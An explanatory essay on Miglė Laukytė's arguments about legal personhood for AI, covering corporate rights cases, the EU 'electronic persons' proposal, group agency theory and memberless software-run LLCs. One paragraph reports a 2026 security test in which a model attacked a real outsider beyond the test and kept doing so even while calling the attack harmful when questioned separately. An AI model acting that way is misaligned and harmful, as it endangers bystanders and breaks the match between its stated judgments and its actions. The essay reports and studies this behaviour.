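# Miglė Laukytė on AI as a legal person and the comparison with corporations

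## Legal persons, corporations and the European proposal of 2017

Miglė Laukytė is a legal scholar at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona who works on the legal status of artificial intelligence. Lawyers long ago found a way to treat a corporation as a holder of rights and duties, and her main question is whether any of that work can be reused for AI. She has given two different answers. In 2017 she argued from corporations to rights for some computer systems; later she argued that "person" had been the wrong word for corporations all along, and that "intelligent machine" suits both them and AI better. (She signs her papers "Migle Laukyte", without the accents.)

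Laukytė earned her doctorate at the University of Bologna with a dissertation on the present and future legal regulation of intelligent computer programs. She then worked at the European University Institute in Florence, including on a European project about liability for automated technologies. From September 2015 to June 2019 she held a fellowship at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid for a project named ALLIES ("Artificially InteLLigent EntitIES"). According to the university's profile of her, the project had two questions: whether we can work out how to deal with AI by looking at the legal world we have already built for corporations, and what analogies between corporations and AI could serve as a basis for giving AI rights in the future. The second question goes much further than the first, since a legislator could borrow registers or insurance rules from company law without giving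 AI any rights.

Her current university, UPF, lists her as associate professor in artificial intelligence and law and coordinator of its doctoral programme in law. She is also listed as a 2022 to 2025 member of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission.

### What a legal person is

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties of its own, whether or not it is human. A natural person is a human being. A shop assistant is both, while the company that employs her is only a legal person. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, writes that Western legal systems largely agree in recognising natural persons, meaning human beings who have been born, and artificial persons, such as limited companies and states. Under the traditional scheme everything else is a thing, and this currently includes AI systems.

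Philosophers often use "person" to mean a being that can weigh moral reasons and act on them. Legal personhood does not require that ability, and it has never corresponded exactly to being rational or being human. An infant is a legal person, although adults must administer the infant's rights and no court will hold the infant responsible for anything. Kurki calls this passive legal personhood and distinguishes it from active legal personhood, in which someone manages their own affairs and is responsible for them. Legal systems have also withheld full status from people who plainly could reason, most notoriously slaves, and married women under the old common-law rule that merged much of a wife's legal standing into her husband's.

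Some lawyers say that holding any right or any duty makes something a legal person, while others require both. A New York court required both in a 2014 case about a chimpanzee, reasoning that an animal unable to bear duties should not receive the rights of human beings. Kurki points out that this requirement would also exclude infants. With AI, the question tends to be whether duties without rights are enough. The European proposal of 2017, described below, specified a duty for robots to pay for the damage they do and mentioned no rights.

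The American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld argued in the 1910s that lawyers were using the word "right" for several distinct legal positions. Laukytė (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, builds on his four-part analysis. Suppose a baking company agrees to buy ten tonnes of flour from a mill, at a fixed price, for delivery on Monday.

- The company has a claim to the flour, because the mill now has a duty to deliver it. A claim always has someone else's duty on the other end.
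- Before signing, the company had a privilege to bid for the flour, meaning simply that it was doing nothing forbidden. Nobody owed it any help, and a rival bakery could have outbid it.
- In signing, the company used a power, an ability to change the legal situation. Neither side owed the other anything that morning; by the afternoon one owed flour and the other money.
- After signing, the company has an immunity against a change of price. The mill cannot raise it alone, because the mill has no power to rewrite the contract.

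A director signs for the company, and the law counts the signature as the company's act. Laukytė adds that such rights bring duties, so a legal system that grants an agent the right to form a contract should also bind it to perform the contract. The four parts can be granted separately, which matters for the rest of her argument. A legislature could give a computer system the power to conclude contracts but deny it the privilege of owning a house. Asking whether AI should be "a legal person" therefore settles very little until someone specifies which claims, privileges, powers, immunities and duties they mean.

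Theorists also disagree about what it takes to hold a claim at all. Kurki illustrates the two main theories with a debt that Maria owes Ali. On the will theory, Ali holds a right because he can choose to demand the money or waive the debt. On the interest theory, he holds it because being paid is good for him. Animals can suffer but cannot waive a debt, so they could hold rights on the interest theory but not on the will theory. The reverse is plausibly true of software, since a program that negotiates payments can demand or waive one even if nothing is ever good or bad for the program.

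### How American corporations gained rights

American law gives corporations unusually extensive rights. Kurki calls it idiosyncratic that corporations in the United States count as constitutional persons, with some of the protections the Constitution gives to people. Writers on the subject often cite three US Supreme Court decisions, which concern quite different rights.

The oldest case concerned Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, whose trustees received a charter from the British crown in 1769. After independence, the state legislature passed an act altering the charter without the college's consent. In *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to one according to Constituting America, that the charter was a contract and that the state had therefore violated the constitutional clause forbidding states to impair the obligation of contracts.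 In Hohfeld's terms, the trustees had an immunity because the legislature lacked the power to change their charter.

In the US Supreme Court's opinion in the Dartmouth College case, Chief Justice John Marshall described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". He added that it has only the properties its charter confers, either expressly or because it could not exist without them. *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021), a law review article, criticizes scholars for finding "talismanic meaning" in these two sentences. The criticism seems fair, since the justices were deciding whether a state could rewrite a college's charter, not developing a general theory of corporate rights. Still, Marshall's idea suits AI rather well. If a legal person of this type has only the properties its makers give it, nobody needs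 to establish whether it "really" is a person before creating it.

*Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) concerned a film attacking Hillary Clinton that a nonprofit corporation, Citizens United, wanted to distribute during the 2008 primary elections. Federal law then barred corporations and trade unions from paying for such broadcasts out of their general funds. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the ban violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Since then, corporations have been free to spend as much as they like on political messages, provided they act independently of the candidates. They still may not give money directly to federal candidates.

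In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014), the owners of three family businesses, among them the craft-shop chain Hobby Lobby, objected on religious grounds to four of the twenty contraceptive methods that federal rules required their employees' health insurance to cover. They believed these four could destroy a fertilised egg. Defying the rules would have cost Hobby Lobby about $475 million a year. The owners relied on the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which bars the federal government from substantially burdening a person's exercise of religion unless it has a compelling reason and no less restrictive way of acting on it. The government replied that a for-profit business cannot exercise religion.

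Five justices sided with the owners. Federal law already defined "person" to include corporations, and the government had conceded that nonprofit corporations counted. The majority found no definition that would include human beings and nonprofits but exclude businesses. The rules then failed the test because officials had already devised an accommodation for religious nonprofits and could have offered the same to these companies. The decision is narrow, since it interprets a statute without settling the constitutional question and covers only closely held companies, which have few owners, often one family. According to the summary published by Justia, a legal website, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that religious freedom should belong to people and not to artificial entities. Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan, who also dissented, declined to join that part of her opinion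 and thought the government should win whether or not corporations had religious freedom.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, called corporate personhood a "familiar legal fiction" whose purpose is to protect human beings, namely the shareholders, officers and employees. Protecting Hobby Lobby's religious freedom protected that of the family that owned it. This bears on Laukytė's question, because anyone who wants to extend corporate rights to a computer system on the same basis has to name the people those rights would protect, or else find a different justification. But none of the three decisions depended on a corporation having thoughts or feelings of its own, so a machine's lack of them would not by itself rule out the comparison.

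### Electronic persons

European politicians approached the question as a problem about accidents. In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution adopted on 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to prepare legislation on robots. Parliament cannot propose European laws itself, and the resolution changed no one's rights. Laukytė's paper on artificial agents had appeared online in September 2016, so she was not responding to the vote.

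Parliament worried about a gap in liability, the law on who must pay for harm. Under the existing rules, a victim could recover damages when the cause was traced to a particular human being, such as the robot's maker, owner or user, who could have foreseen and avoided the harm. A victim could also sue the producer, but had to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A delivery robot that has learned from months on the streets might one day swerve into a cyclist in a way nobody could have predicted. The maker might show that the robot left the factory without a fault, and the owner that she followed the instructions. Members feared that in such cases the traditional rules would not identify anyone who had to pay. Members also saw a similar difficulty with contracts, once machines could choose their counterparties and negotiate terms.

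The resolution listed six solutions for the Commission to study. The first five were compulsory insurance, as for cars; a compensation fund; limited liability for makers, owners or users who paid into the fund; a choice between one fund for all robots and separate funds for each category; and a public register in which a number would link each robot to its fund and show the limits of its liability. Only the sixth concerned personhood. The Commission might consider, "in the long run", a legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause", and perhaps also for robots that dealt independently with third parties.

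Together, the six options closely resemble company law. A registered robot with a fund behind it and a cap on its backers' losses is already close to a limited company, and the sixth option would have added legal personality. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who wrote the report behind the resolution, made the comparison herself in an interview published by EU Reporter. She spoke of a limited "e-personality" similar to that of companies, at least for compensation, and added that it was "not for tomorrow". The resolution itself states that for the present responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. It also applied largely to machines with bodies. Parliament's list of a smart robot's characteristics included "at least a minor physical support", so a trading program or a chatbot would have struggled to qualify.

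Despite this caution, 162 experts attacked the idea in an open letter. In April 2018, Delvaux answered that Parliament had never meant to give robots human rights and had only asked for a study, Agence Europe reported.

The European Parliament dropped the idea on 20 October 2020, when it adopted a second resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions. This resolution covered software as well as robots. Parliament now considered it "not necessary" to give AI systems legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. A draft regulation attached to the resolution proposed that any reform begin by clarifying that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

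In its second resolution, Parliament still accepted that the gap of 2017 was real, and that it may be very difficult, or even impossible, to trace a particular harmful act back to a human decision. But it proposed a different remedy. A court need not find out whose decision caused the harm if the law makes whoever controlled the risk liable, much as it can hold a car's owner liable. Parliament therefore proposed to make the operators of AI systems liable, including companies that run a system in the background by supplying its data and continuing support. Operators of high-risk systems would be liable even without fault. For other systems, a court would presume that the operator was at fault unless the operator proved otherwise. If there were several operators, the victim could recover the whole sum from any one of them, and the operators would then divide the cost among themselves.

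For the cyclist this is probably the better arrangement. An electronic person can compensate her only if somebody has given it money, and the insurance and funds that would provide that money work just as well without it. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, reports that the need for assets was the main reason the proposal came to look impractical. But she argues that victims still lack sufficient guarantees of redress where the production chain is too complex or the chain of causation breaks, and that a legal relationship with the AI system itself might be simpler than tracing makers and operators around the world. She also notes that the 2017 text spoke of electronic persons only "in the long run", and thinks it too early to treat the refusal of 2020 as final. Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020), in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, had already argued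 a month after the vote that Parliament got it wrong.

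## The 2017 argument from group agents to artificial agents

While the European Parliament was asking who would pay for an accident, Laukytė had for some years been asking what a machine would have to be able to do before it made sense to give it rights. In *Artificial and autonomous* (2012) she considered adding artificial agents to human beings and corporations as a third class of autonomous persons. "Artificial agent" is her term for a computer system, with or without a robot body, that acts in its surroundings with some independence. She conceded that the discussion was hypothetical because nobody had yet built the kind of machine she had in mind, but she expected personhood to look more realistic once engineers had built in autonomy. Her *Artificial agents* (2014) turned to the capacities a machine would need, and drew largely on *Group Agency* (2011) by the philosophers Christian List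 and Philip Pettit.

A group agent, in List and Pettit's sense, is an organised group that can hold aims and act on them as one body. Corporations are the standard example. In the 2017 article, Laukytė argues that if an artificial agent meets the conditions on which we give group agents rights, it should have similar rights. The four conditions are that the agent is rational, that it is interactive, and that we can ascribe responsibility and personhood to it. She does not claim that any existing machine meets all four. She reasons that corporations are not human either, so if a machine matched them in every relevant way, it would be inconsistent to treat it differently because it is not human.

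Software that falls short of the four conditions does not refute an argument of this form. The assumption that group agents have their rights because they meet those conditions is easier to challenge, because List and Pettit themselves add that the rights must benefit human beings.

### Rationality and interaction

On List and Pettit's basic account, an agent has a representation of how things are, a goal for how they should be, and the ability to act to achieve that goal. Laukytė illustrates this with a thermostat set to 25 °C in a room at 15 °C. If the thermostat turns the heating up, we can make sense of its behaviour as the pursuit of its goal. If it is in working order but cools the room to 10 °C, we cannot, and it is not a rational agent.

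She adds that a thermostat does not want anything. She follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in taking the "intentional stance", which means explaining a thing's behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them, without looking at what goes on inside it. People do this when they assume that a chess program will protect its queen, or when a newspaper reports that a firm cut prices because it expected a new competitor. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, goes further than Dennett and treats the success of such explanations as evidence that the thing really is an agent. On his view, economists who model firms as profit-maximisers have such evidence that firms are agents.

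A group can be credited with beliefs and goals of its own because it can end up with an attitude that none of its members holds. Suppose three directors will buy a rival company only if the price is fair, the regulator will approve and the key staff will stay. Each director doubts a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two. If the board votes on the conditions one at a time, each passes by two votes to one, and the board has committed itself to buying, even though every director would refuse if deciding alone. List points to formal results of this kind. The group's attitudes still depend on the members' attitudes and on the voting procedure (philosophers call this supervenience), but nobody could work them out by polling the directors on the purchase itself. He also suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, with people as the hardware.

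A working thermostat passes the test of rationality, and Laukytė agrees that nobody would give it rights. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) similarly objects that List and Pettit's model describes the mechanical structure of agency but leaves out deliberation and norms. Laukytė's second condition, interaction, begins to bring norms in. Anything that acts will affect other agents. If the effects are large enough, some of those agents gain or lose, and it makes sense to ask whether they were entitled to the gain and whether anyone is responsible for the loss. Agents also fill roles, such as buyer or carer, and we can ask what others may expect of them in those roles and what they need to fill them.

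The interaction condition rules out very little, since on Laukytė's own account anything that acts in an environment meets it automatically. It explains why the question of rights comes up at all. Whether an agent qualifies therefore depends mostly on the two remaining conditions.

### Responsibility and the child soldier

In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness from top to bottom of the company, but List recounts that the courts never held any individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Theorists of group agency conclude that we should be able to hold the company itself responsible. The European Parliament worried about a similar responsibility gap with robots. But such a gap proves little on its own. List observes that a hurricane is not responsible for the enormous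 damage it can cause, even when there is nobody to blame.

So List and Pettit ask what an agent must be like before we can hold it responsible, and they give three requirements:

- **Normative significance:** the agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- **Normative judgment:** it has the understanding and the evidence to judge the options in those terms.
- **Control:** it can determine which option it takes.

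Laukytė applies these conditions to a military robot that comes upon a child soldier preparing to shoot at civilians. The robot easily meets the condition of normative significance, because its action has moral consequences whether it fires or holds back, even if its calculations include no moral considerations.

Control is harder to establish, because one can ask whether the robot or its designers control what it does. Laukytė borrows List and Pettit's answer to the same question about groups: members produce a group's actions without taking away the group's control, just as neurons produce a person's actions without taking away hers. Laukytė argues that designers likewise leave an autonomous machine some control of its own. But designers are not parts of a machine as neurons are parts of a person, so List's comparison with parents fits machines better. Parents do much to shape their children,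 but we do not normally hold them responsible for what their adult children do. List adds that designers, owners and operators are still responsible for their own part in any harm.

Laukytė calls normative judgment the most difficult requirement. The robot must understand what is at stake and decide whether using deadly force on a child is a lesser evil than leaving civilians to be shot. A corporation can rely on its members for this understanding, but a robot has no members. Laukytė replies that a robot could learn by watching people who behave rightly, and would then behave rightly even if it did not understand why. She adds that nothing in the nature of its programming rules out real moral reasoning later, and that we can already interpret some behaviour from the intentional stance, as if practical reasoning lay behind it.

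These replies are in tension. The first is a concession that imitation falls short of the understanding the requirement demands. The second is a reasonable guess about the future. The third comes close to dropping the requirement, because if we judge only by behaviour, a good enough imitation is as good as understanding. But it also turns the problem into one that people can investigate, namely whether a machine's apparently moral behaviour persists when the situation changes.

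In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted an attack on a real person who had nothing to do with the test. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulation, giving the model more and more evidence that its target was a real outsider. As the evidence increased, the model answered more often, when questioned separately, that an attack would do harm, but it attacked just as often. They found similar mismatches in most of the other models they tried, though only in cybersecurity exercises. List's version of the requirement says that an agent must make normative judgments and respond appropriately to them, and here the model failed to do the second. Sensible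 answers to moral questions are therefore weak evidence of how a system will act. The failure does not prove that the model lacked the capacity, since people who knowingly do wrong are still responsible. It also makes the intentional stance harder to apply, because the model's answers and actions support opposite interpretations.

The law may require less than this. Laukytė maps the three requirements onto the American law of negligence, in which a claimant must show a duty, a breach, harm that the breach foreseeably caused, and damages. She thinks a breach makes no sense unless the defendant could understand what was at stake. A referee whose comments List prints points out that courts judge negligence by an objective standard. They ask whether the conduct was reasonable and do not require a moral judgment of the individual defendant. A machine that cannot reason morally could therefore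 still be negligent in the legal sense, with its owner liable for the result. List acknowledges this possibility but does not pursue it. If the referee is right, Laukytė's hardest requirement matters less for liability than for rights.

### Personhood as something an agent does

List and Pettit hold what they call a "performative" view of personhood, in which a person is anything that can be a competent party to a system of obligations, taking on duties to others and holding others to theirs. Laukytė prefers this to two alternatives. One defines persons by their likeness to human beings, which would rate mannequins too highly. The other defines them by some inner essence, which she considers too speculative to be of practical use.

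She extends the view to machines by way of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanging written messages tries to tell a machine from a human being. Other writers have proposed tests of the same general type for intelligence and consciousness, and she reasons that, since these qualities are so close to personhood, such tests support ascribing personhood to machines as well. This step is loose. List keeps agency and consciousness apart: outsiders can establish the first by studying what a thing does, whereas the second is a matter of subjective experience. A machine might honour every agreement it made and feel nothing. But Laukytė hardly needs the step. If being a person just is being able to take part in a system of obligations, a machine with that ability qualifies without any detour through consciousness. (She later gave up the word "person" for corporations and machines alike.)

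### Two differences between companies and machines

Laukytė answers two objections to the comparison. The first is that a corporation consists of people and a machine does not. She replies, following List and Pettit, that a group agent is a single entity whose agency is not the sum of its members' agency, as the example of the directors above shows. If the members' separate decisions do not settle what the group decides, having members cannot be what makes something an agent.

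Setting the members aside works for agency in general, but not for normative judgment, because Laukytė has already accepted that groups draw that ability from their members. List recognizes this difficulty and answers that what matters is whether others can challenge the agent with moral reasons and get reasons back, a quality that Pettit calls conversability. A company can achieve this through its staff, with compliance departments and ethics committees. A machine would need some other mechanism, and there is no obvious reason why only one mechanism could work. Still, the corporate case shows only that a body made up of people capable of moral reasoning can reason morally. It gives no independent support to the claim that a body without such people can do so, and List does not claim that truly conversable AI systems already exist.

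The other objection concerns autonomy. A group can act only through its members, but its organisation determines how their attitudes combine. A democratic group adopts the majority's view, and a tyranny adopts the dictator's. A machine's autonomy comes from its makers. Laukytė defines an autonomous machine as one that learns from experience, becomes able to do more as it learns, and acts over long periods without direct control by humans or other agents. Critics might say that this autonomy is too weak to meet some minimum required of a responsible member of society.

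Laukytė replies that the limits are technological and may not last. This reply has held up, given that AISI cites the growing use of models for long unsupervised tasks as a reason for studying their conduct. She also doubts that a single minimum makes sense for two such different kinds of autonomy, since they support different capacities. But she fits rights to capacities, so if the capacities differ, the rights should too, and the "similar rights" of her thesis may not be very similar.

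### Enabling rights

If a machine met all four conditions, Laukytė would give it what she calls enabling rights, which are matched to an agent's capacities and allow it to exercise them. She compares them with the "primary goods" of the political philosopher John Rawls, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which he thought every rational person would want whatever else they wanted. Unlike Rawls's list, which is the same for everyone, enabling rights vary with the capacity they support. Any rational agent, human or not, could hold some of them, and each right brings duties with it.

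For example, a hospital's diagnostic system that can choose and prescribe drugs might have enabling rights that include a power to issue prescriptions and a claim against the hospital for access to patients' records. Its duties might include keeping those records confidential and compensating patients for mistakes. Assets or insurance would have to back the duty to compensate, as they would for Parliament's electronic persons, and List accepts the same requirement for AI systems in general. These rights and duties don't imply a right to vote or to marry.

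Laukytė thinks that how specific such rights should be depends on the case and on the kind of society people want. She warns that the broader the capacity the law protects, the more it puts all holders of that capacity on an equal footing. If the law attached rights to rationality in general, human beings, companies and machines would all have a claim to the same rights. Her own first condition is so easy to meet that the warning applies to her theory as much as to any other.

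Being able to do something is not enough to give an agent a right to do it, either. A program that can send ten million letters a day does not have a right to send them just because it can. Laukytė accepts this and writes that the reasons for a right have to go beyond the agent's capacities and include how it will interact with everyone else.

### Human benefit or a shared society

List and Pettit argue that the law should recognise group agents' rights only as far as doing so benefits human beings. Briggs (2012), in *The Normative Standing of Group Agents*, notes that on their view group rights should be more limited than individual rights, and objects to their account of what makes such rights worth granting. Laukytė calls List and Pettit's test anthropocentric. She finds it perfectly reasonable for groups, since people create them, but thinks it leaves out how much people also depend on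 groups. Nobody lives entirely outside a community, and groups and their members shape each other's attitudes.

She proposes what she calls an inter-relational viewpoint. We should ask what kind of society we would be making by giving rights to a machine, and whether we would like to live in it, rather than how humans stand to benefit. She hopes this viewpoint can also reconcile machines' rights with human ones, because people are part of a shared environment and whatever lets it thrive lets them thrive too.

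Laukytė grants that the two questions may often have the same answer. Suppose that letting trading programs sue one another made shares slightly cheaper to trade but filled the courts with disputes between machines. Her question draws attention to the crowded courts at once, but anyone applying List and Pettit's test carefully would count them too, because people need courts. The two approaches give different answers only if the shared environment matters for its own sake, and Laukytė wavers on whether it does. In her closing remarks she writes of improving "our lot" through the environment, which is an indirect benefit to humans. She then recommends Deep Ecology, the philosopher Arne Naess's view that nature has value whether or not it is useful to humans or animals. She also quotes with approval the writer James Hughes's hope for a global society of "equal citizens", based on their capacity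 for "thought and feeling". Feeling is not among her four conditions, and equal citizenship goes far beyond the modest, fitted rights she has just described.

List's later version of the test is easier to apply because it specifies whose interests count. He distinguishes rights that protect a being that matters in itself from derivative rights, which the law grants because they serve some other good. For example, a university can own buildings and hire staff because society needs universities, not because the university would suffer without these rights. List argues that corporations and AI systems may have derivative rights if those rights promote the interests of beings that matter in themselves, meaning humans and perhaps other animals. He suspects that AI systems with limited autonomy fail this test and that more capable ones might pass it. AI systems could acquire the stronger, non-derivative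 rights only if they were conscious or had the potential to be, which he considered very hypothetical in 2021.

Early British and American corporations could operate only within their own country and could not control other corporations. Later law lifted those limits, and by the time of *Hobby Lobby* a family business could assert religious convictions. Laukytė thinks that artificial agents might follow a similar path, but denies that they should do so merely because corporations did, since what the law has done doesn't show what it ought to do. The reasons for each extension must be good and must also apply to machines.

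Her main example suggests what such reasons look like. She attributes corporations' ability to sue and be sued to the *Dartmouth College* decision, though that ruling was about a charter, and explains it by the growing role of corporations in society and an interest in promoting economic growth and risk-taking. These reasons concern public benefit and have little to do with whether a corporation is rational or can tell right from wrong. If this is the kind of reason that carries over to machines, meeting the four conditions would show that a machine could use a right, but someone would still have to show what good would come of granting it.

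## From the legal person to the intelligent machine, 2019 onwards

Laukytė presented *AI as a legal person* (2019) at a conference on AI and law in Montreal in June 2019. In 2017 she had used the rights of corporations as a guide to what AI might one day deserve. She explains why she changed her mind in *The intelligent machine* (2021), which appeared online in 2020. She now argues that corporations gained many of those rights through a mistake, and that legislators would repeat it if they made AI a legal person.

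The mistake concerns the word "person". Lawyers used it for corporations as a fiction, and Laukytė thinks the trouble began when they stopped keeping legal persons clearly apart from human ones. Corporations could then claim human rights on the ground that they were persons too. AI would be able to make the same claims if it joined the same category, whose non-human members are already, she writes, in "constant friction with humans". So instead of adding AI to the category she would take corporations out of it, and treat both as intelligent machines. (She leaves aside the other non-humans that some legal systems count as persons, such as idols.)

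### From a shared word to shared rights

Discussing the *Hobby Lobby* decision on religious freedom, Laukytė argues that if a company and the family that owns it are both persons, then in theory the company could have any right the family has. She finds it ironic that the Supreme Court gave a corporation a human right because of its owners, when textbooks define a corporation as something that exists separately from them.

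In practice, lawyers do not extend every attribute of one kind of legal person to another. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University whose work Laukytė discusses, remarks in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) that nobody thinks two corporations can marry or two humans can merge. The majority in *Hobby Lobby* relied partly on the statutory definition of "person", which is the habit Laukytė complains of, but the word probably only made the decision easier to reach and did not settle it.

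She suspects that something similar is already happening with AI. Hamilton's *Impersonations* (2009), which she cites, criticised the way people give bots personalities and called the bot "the archetypical case of the posthuman person". Laukytė also worries that if companies bring robots into society for profit alone, robots will follow the same path as corporations. She thinks they would turn out better with social purposes built into them.

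### Dan-Cohen's company without people

The phrase "intelligent machine" comes from the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, whose book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* first came out in 1986. As Laukytė summarises him, Dan-Cohen distinguishes the view that law protects individual autonomy and freedom from the view that it promotes social welfare and utility.

A woman's right to choose her religion is based on autonomy, so she keeps it even if her neighbours would be happier without her church. A baking company's right to enforce its contract with a mill is easier to explain by utility, because people get their bread more reliably if businesses can enforce their agreements. If some version of that right began to do more harm than good, a legislature could cut it back, and the company could not complain that its autonomy had been violated.

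Dan-Cohen argues that utility, but not individual autonomy, can justify corporations' rights. He allows some exceptions, and devotes a chapter to the autonomy rights that corporations might claim, derivatively or in their own name. Laukytė calls that discussion valuable but does not take it up.

Dan-Cohen illustrates his view with an imaginary company, Personless, Inc., whose story Reyes (2021) retells in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*. Rupert Personless and his partners form a corporation to make small widgets. It hires workers, opens factories and sells shares to the public. The founders retire, and professional managers take control. Then the corporation buys back all its shares, dismisses all its employees and hands management over to computers, which leaves it with no human owners, managers or employees. It still makes the same widgets, can own property and enforce contracts, and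 must perform them. It also still gives to local charities and supports politicians whose positions suit its business. Dan-Cohen says that the change did not alter the company's legal status in any important way.

He reasons that if it makes so little difference when the last human leaves, "intelligent machine" may be a good way to think about corporations in general, including those full of people. Someone who calls a corporation a machine has to examine how the organisation works, which they could ignore if they called it a person and treated it as an individual.

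The story shows that a company can keep its legal status without people, but whether it has people may still affect which rights it ought to have. The two conceptions help explain how. Personless's suppliers and customers still need its contracts to be enforceable, so the utility argument for its contract rights still applies. But suppose the company claimed a religious exemption from a health insurance rule. In *Hobby Lobby*, the exemption protected the beliefs of the family behind the company. Personless has no such family, and it has nobody to insure.

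The company law scholar Elizabeth Pollman, whom Reyes cites, found the metaphor implausible because it supposes a corporation without human involvement. Reyes answers that blockchain technology and machine learning now make nearly real versions of Personless possible. Bayern thinks existing American law permits such a corporation.

### How software could run a company under existing law

Bayern's vehicle is the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible form of business whose owners are known as members. A private document, the operating agreement, determines how the company makes decisions. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

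1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it will do whatever a particular computer system decides.
3. She transfers to the company the equipment that the system runs on, along with any intellectual property in it.
4. She gives up her membership.

The company now has no members, and its operating agreement gives legal effect to the system's decisions. The company can buy a house or sue a tenant. The system need not be intelligent in any particular sense; Bayern requires only that a court can verify its output. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, objects that a few "if" statements would be enough. The system need not meet any of Laukytė's four conditions of 2017, so with a suitable operating agreement even her thermostat could own a house through such a company. The company would still need some arrangement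 for hiring a lawyer, because it can lose a lawsuit by default if it does not answer.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. In more than twenty states, LLC law follows a uniform act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, points out that this is a default rule, which the operating agreement may change or remove. New York's statute allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides. Matthew Scherer, another writer on AI and law, replies that courts would not let a company continue without members, whatever the statutes literally permit.

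Bayern asks who would bring the case. Suppose a homeowner sells her house to such a company at the agreed price and later learns that a program made the purchase. It is hard to see why she should get the house back and keep the money. Bayern also describes a way around the fourth step. The founder can create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both, so that each company always has a member. Corporate statutes generally stop shares held in such a circle from voting, but typical LLC statutes have no such rule.

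Scherer may well be right about what legislators intended, since a period for finding a new member is an odd place to hide a licence for permanently ownerless companies. The circular version is harder to answer, because it doesn't use that period at all. Legislators could also create such companies openly: Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined the idea of "non-human corporations" in June 2026, as Brakel (2026) recounts in *Should AIs be people too?*

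One permissive state would probably be enough for the whole of the United States, because American courts leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed. Burri (2018) makes a parallel argument about the European Union in *Free Movement of Algorithms*. The EU treaties give companies freedom of establishment, and the Court of Justice has held that a company that exists in one member state can require the others to recognise it. Burri concludes that if a company housing an AI system were valid in one member state, the others would have to accept it as a legal person. He thought Parliament's electronic persons were much less likely, because he doubted that the EU had the power to create them or that its members would agree to do so.

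Burri accepts that if no human being controls the company, a member state may act to make sure that somebody can answer for its crimes. The state could require the company to name a responsible human being on its letterhead or in a public register, but it could not refuse to recognise the company.

### Which rights the company could use

Laukytė writes that Bayern's company can use rights under both private and public law, while Dan-Cohen's Personless can use only private-law rights, and only as long as they are directly or indirectly connected with its goals. Private law governs dealings such as sales, leases and claims for damages, while public law governs relations with the state and includes constitutional rights. So Personless could buy steel for its widgets and sue a supplier who delivered scrap, but it could not invoke free speech to pay for an election campaign.

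This contrast fits neither source very well. Bayern says that constitutional rights are not his concern, and that he means only a "thin" kind of legal personhood, enough to make contracts, own property and go to court. The longer list comes from another American law professor, Lynn LoPucki. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, LoPucki says that an algorithm in charge of an LLC has rights to privacy, equal protection and free speech, and perhaps to spend money on political campaigns. The inference is natural, because once software controls an ordinary LLC, a court would need a reason to deny that LLC the constitutional rights other LLCs have. Laukytė is therefore probably right about where Bayern's method could lead, though he does not argue for that result.

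Personless supports politicians in Dan-Cohen's own story. This need not contradict his theory, because the story describes what the law lets a corporation do, while the theory concerns what could justify it. But the example shows that requiring a connection with the company's goals is a weak limit, since helping to elect a friendly politician may serve a widget maker's goals very well. In Laukytė's version, only the restriction to private law rules out such support.

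That restriction does not follow from the distinction between autonomy and utility either. Burri's companies would rely on freedom of establishment, a right against governments that one can defend on grounds of utility because it helps businesses trade across borders. Protection against having a factory seized without compensation is another public-law right with an obvious economic use. Someone who accepts Dan-Cohen's theory would have to judge each right by the good it does, and some public-law rights would meet that standard.

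### Behind the corporate veil

Courts sometimes disregard the separation between a company and its owners and hold the owners liable for what the company did. Lawyers call this piercing the corporate veil. Laukytė observes that judges have so far found human minds behind the veil but may soon find algorithms instead, often ones whose workings nobody can readily examine.

For a creditor, the opacity may be a smaller problem than the lack of anyone else to pay. A creditor asks a court to pierce the veil to reach someone else's money, but there is no one behind Bayern's company. The program has no funds apart from the company's, and after the third of Bayern's steps the company also owns the equipment the program runs on. A court might try to pursue the founder, but she has left. The human on Burri's letterhead would answer for crimes, but nothing in Burri's summary makes that person pay the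 company's debts. Criminal law has a related difficulty because, as LoPucki notes, a government can threaten a human controller with prison but not an algorithm.

One of the anonymous reviewers of Laukytė's article remarked that you cannot hold a watermill liable for killing a fish, which she quotes in a note. The remark is awkward for her comparison of AI with corporations. If AI is not liable because it is a machine, then a corporation that is also a machine should not be liable either, and the victims of a fraudulent company could sue only its managers. Being a machine cannot be enough to rule out liability if corporations remain liable.

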